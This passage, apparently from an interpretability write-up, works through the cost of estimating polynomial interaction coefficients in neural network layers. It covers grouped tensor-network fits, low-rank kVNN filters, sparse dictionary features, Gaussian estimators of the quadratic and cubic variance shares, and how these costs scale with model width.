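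Tensor networks still scale poorly with the number of inputs. In *Efficient Approximation of Volterra Series for High-Dimensional Systems*, Khoshnan, Petritsch and Bagley (2025) calculate that the computation required by a standard algorithm grows with the sixth power of the number of inputs. They propose fitting separate models to small subsets of the inputs and averaging the predictions.

Splitting 768 inputs into 16 groups of 48 would reduce that cost by a factor of about a million. However, only 6% of the pairs of different inputs would fall within a group, and a model restricted to these groups could not represent the other pairs. Including every pair would take at least 262 overlapping groups of 48.

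The averaging causes another problem. Suppose y = x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, where the four inputs are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. One model receives only x₁ and x₂ and learns x₁x₂, while a second receives only x₃ and x₄ and learns x₃x₄. The weights must add up to 1, so the best average is y/2, which leaves 25% of the variance unexplained. With 16 such products and 16 models, the best average leaves 88% unexplained.

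If the inputs are correlated, each model can partly compensate for the inputs it lacks. Khoshnan and colleagues call this "baking" and prove that fitting normally favors it. Baking improves predictions, but the coefficients then include the effects of missing inputs and no longer match the system's kernel.

### Training a network with low-rank kernels

Instead of finding a low-rank description of an existing system, one can train a network that has one from the start. Yun, Krim and Bao (2026), in *kVNN*, build each filter as a sum of powers of projections,

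f(x) = Σ γ₁ᵢ(w₁ᵢ · x) + Σ γ₂ᵢ(w₂ᵢ · x)² + Σ γ₃ᵢ(w₃ᵢ · x)³,

with separate learned directions for each order. They use one squared projection per filter for images and four for video. For 768 inputs, four squared projections take 3,076 numbers instead of 295,296.

Such filters can perform well. The smaller third-order video model of Yun and colleagues was about 4 percentage points more accurate than an older Volterra network of about the same size. In an image-denoising network, the filters matched an ordinary convolutional design while using a third fewer parameters, because the network had fewer layers. When Yun and colleagues kept the depth the same in another denoiser, the filters increased the parameter count from 1.0 to 1.2 million and slightly improved quality.

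These results show that a few products per filter can be enough for a network trained to use them, but not that a conventional network has low-rank kernels. A kVNN trained on the same task could solve it differently from the conventional network, in which case its coefficients would describe only the kVNN.

### What a dictionary changes

A dictionary of 16,384 features has 134 million pairs and 733 billion triples. The 768 coordinates of the activation need only 295,296 quadratic coefficients, so replacing coordinates with features makes the full quadratic table 454 times longer. But most features are off on any given token. If 64 are active, only 2,016 pairs and 41,664 triples can contribute, so it is easy to compute the output or inspect one token.

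Sparsity does not make the coefficients easier to estimate, because each token carries information about only one pair in 67,000. If features fired independently on one token in 256, a given pair would fire together once in 65,536 tokens and a given triple once in 17 million. Two features that each fire on one token in 10,000 would fire together by chance once in 100 million tokens.

We can estimate an interaction from text by taking the average output when both features are on, subtracting the two averages with only one on, and adding the average with neither on. The first average is usually the least certain because it has the fewest examples. If the rest of the text makes the output vary with standard deviation σ, and the features fire together n times, the standard error of the estimate is about σ/√n.

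With 134 million pairs to test, the usual 5% threshold would flag about 6.7 million pairs that have no interaction. A threshold of six standard errors would flag fewer than one such pair on average. But an interaction of size 0.1σ reaches that threshold only after about 3,600 joint occurrences, or 236 million tokens at the rates above. Related features occur together more often than chance, so testing them takes fewer tokens, but the rarest combinations still occur too seldom to test.

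A model can share information between pairs, as PolySAE does with its 64 squared projections. Such a model extrapolates from other pairs to get the coefficient for a pair whose members never occur together.

We can sometimes compute the interaction coefficients from the layer's weights instead of estimating them from data. Suppose a layer's output is exactly xᵀQx, as in a bilinear MLP, and the activation is a sum of features with directions dᵢ and strengths zᵢ. The coefficient of zᵢzⱼ is then 2dᵢᵀQdⱼ, which we can compute even if the two features never fire together. All 134 million coefficients follow from the 295,296 distinct numbers in Q. For other layers, we could use the quadratic part of a polynomial fit as Q, but this would miss interactions from higher-order terms.

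### Measuring a share without finding its terms

We can measure how much of a layer's output lies beyond the linear part from the FVU of a good linear surrogate alone, which takes roughly 77,000 tokens for GPT-2 small. Measuring the share beyond order 2 requires a good quadratic fit and about 30 million tokens.

A wrong assumption does less harm here than in a search for individual terms. If we fit a low-rank quadratic to a layer that is not low-rank, its R² on new data is still a valid, though looser, lower bound on the combined share of orders 1 and 2. But if we read the fitted products as the layer's actual interactions, the same mistake gives us the wrong list, as the Lasso did with the genetic markers.

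For independent standard Gaussian inputs, we can measure the quadratic share with much less data than a quadratic fit needs. Take two independent inputs x and x′, subtract the mean from their outputs y and y′, and average

yy′ · ½[(x · x′)² − x · x − x′ · x′ + d].

The result is the variance due to order 2. With one input, the expression after yy′ is ½(x² − 1)(x′² − 1), the product of two second-order Hermite polynomials divided by 2!. With many inputs, it is the sum of the corresponding products for all the quadratic terms, so this is another use of the kernel trick.

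N tokens provide about N²/2 pairs to average. The random error, as a fraction of the output variance, is roughly √(2M)/N, where M is the number of quadratic coefficients. Reducing this error to one percentage point takes about 77,000 tokens for GPT-2 small, even though there are 295,296 coefficients. The cubic measurement takes about 1.2 million tokens for 76 million coefficients. These measurements give the size of each share, but they provide almost no information about any single product.

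This formula, like the identity that Haris and colleagues use, describes a layer's response to Gaussian noise, but we still need the polynomial fit on real text.

### What happens as models get wider

Going from 768 to 4,096 inputs multiplies the number of linear coefficients by about 5, quadratic ones by 28 and cubic ones by 151. A linear surrogate therefore still takes little compute to fit. Collecting the roughly 840 million tokens needed for a full quadratic fit is practical, but the covariance matrix would take about 280 terabytes. One would have to fit the quadratic surrogate by gradient descent instead, which Whipp found can stop far short of the best solution even for a linear surrogate.

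The Gaussian measurement scales better. At 4,096 inputs, measuring the quadratic share would take about 410,000 samples, and the cubic share about 15 million. A complete list of cubic terms would have 11.5 billion entries for each output. For wide models, any readable list must therefore come from structure in the weights or from a search restricted to features that are active together.
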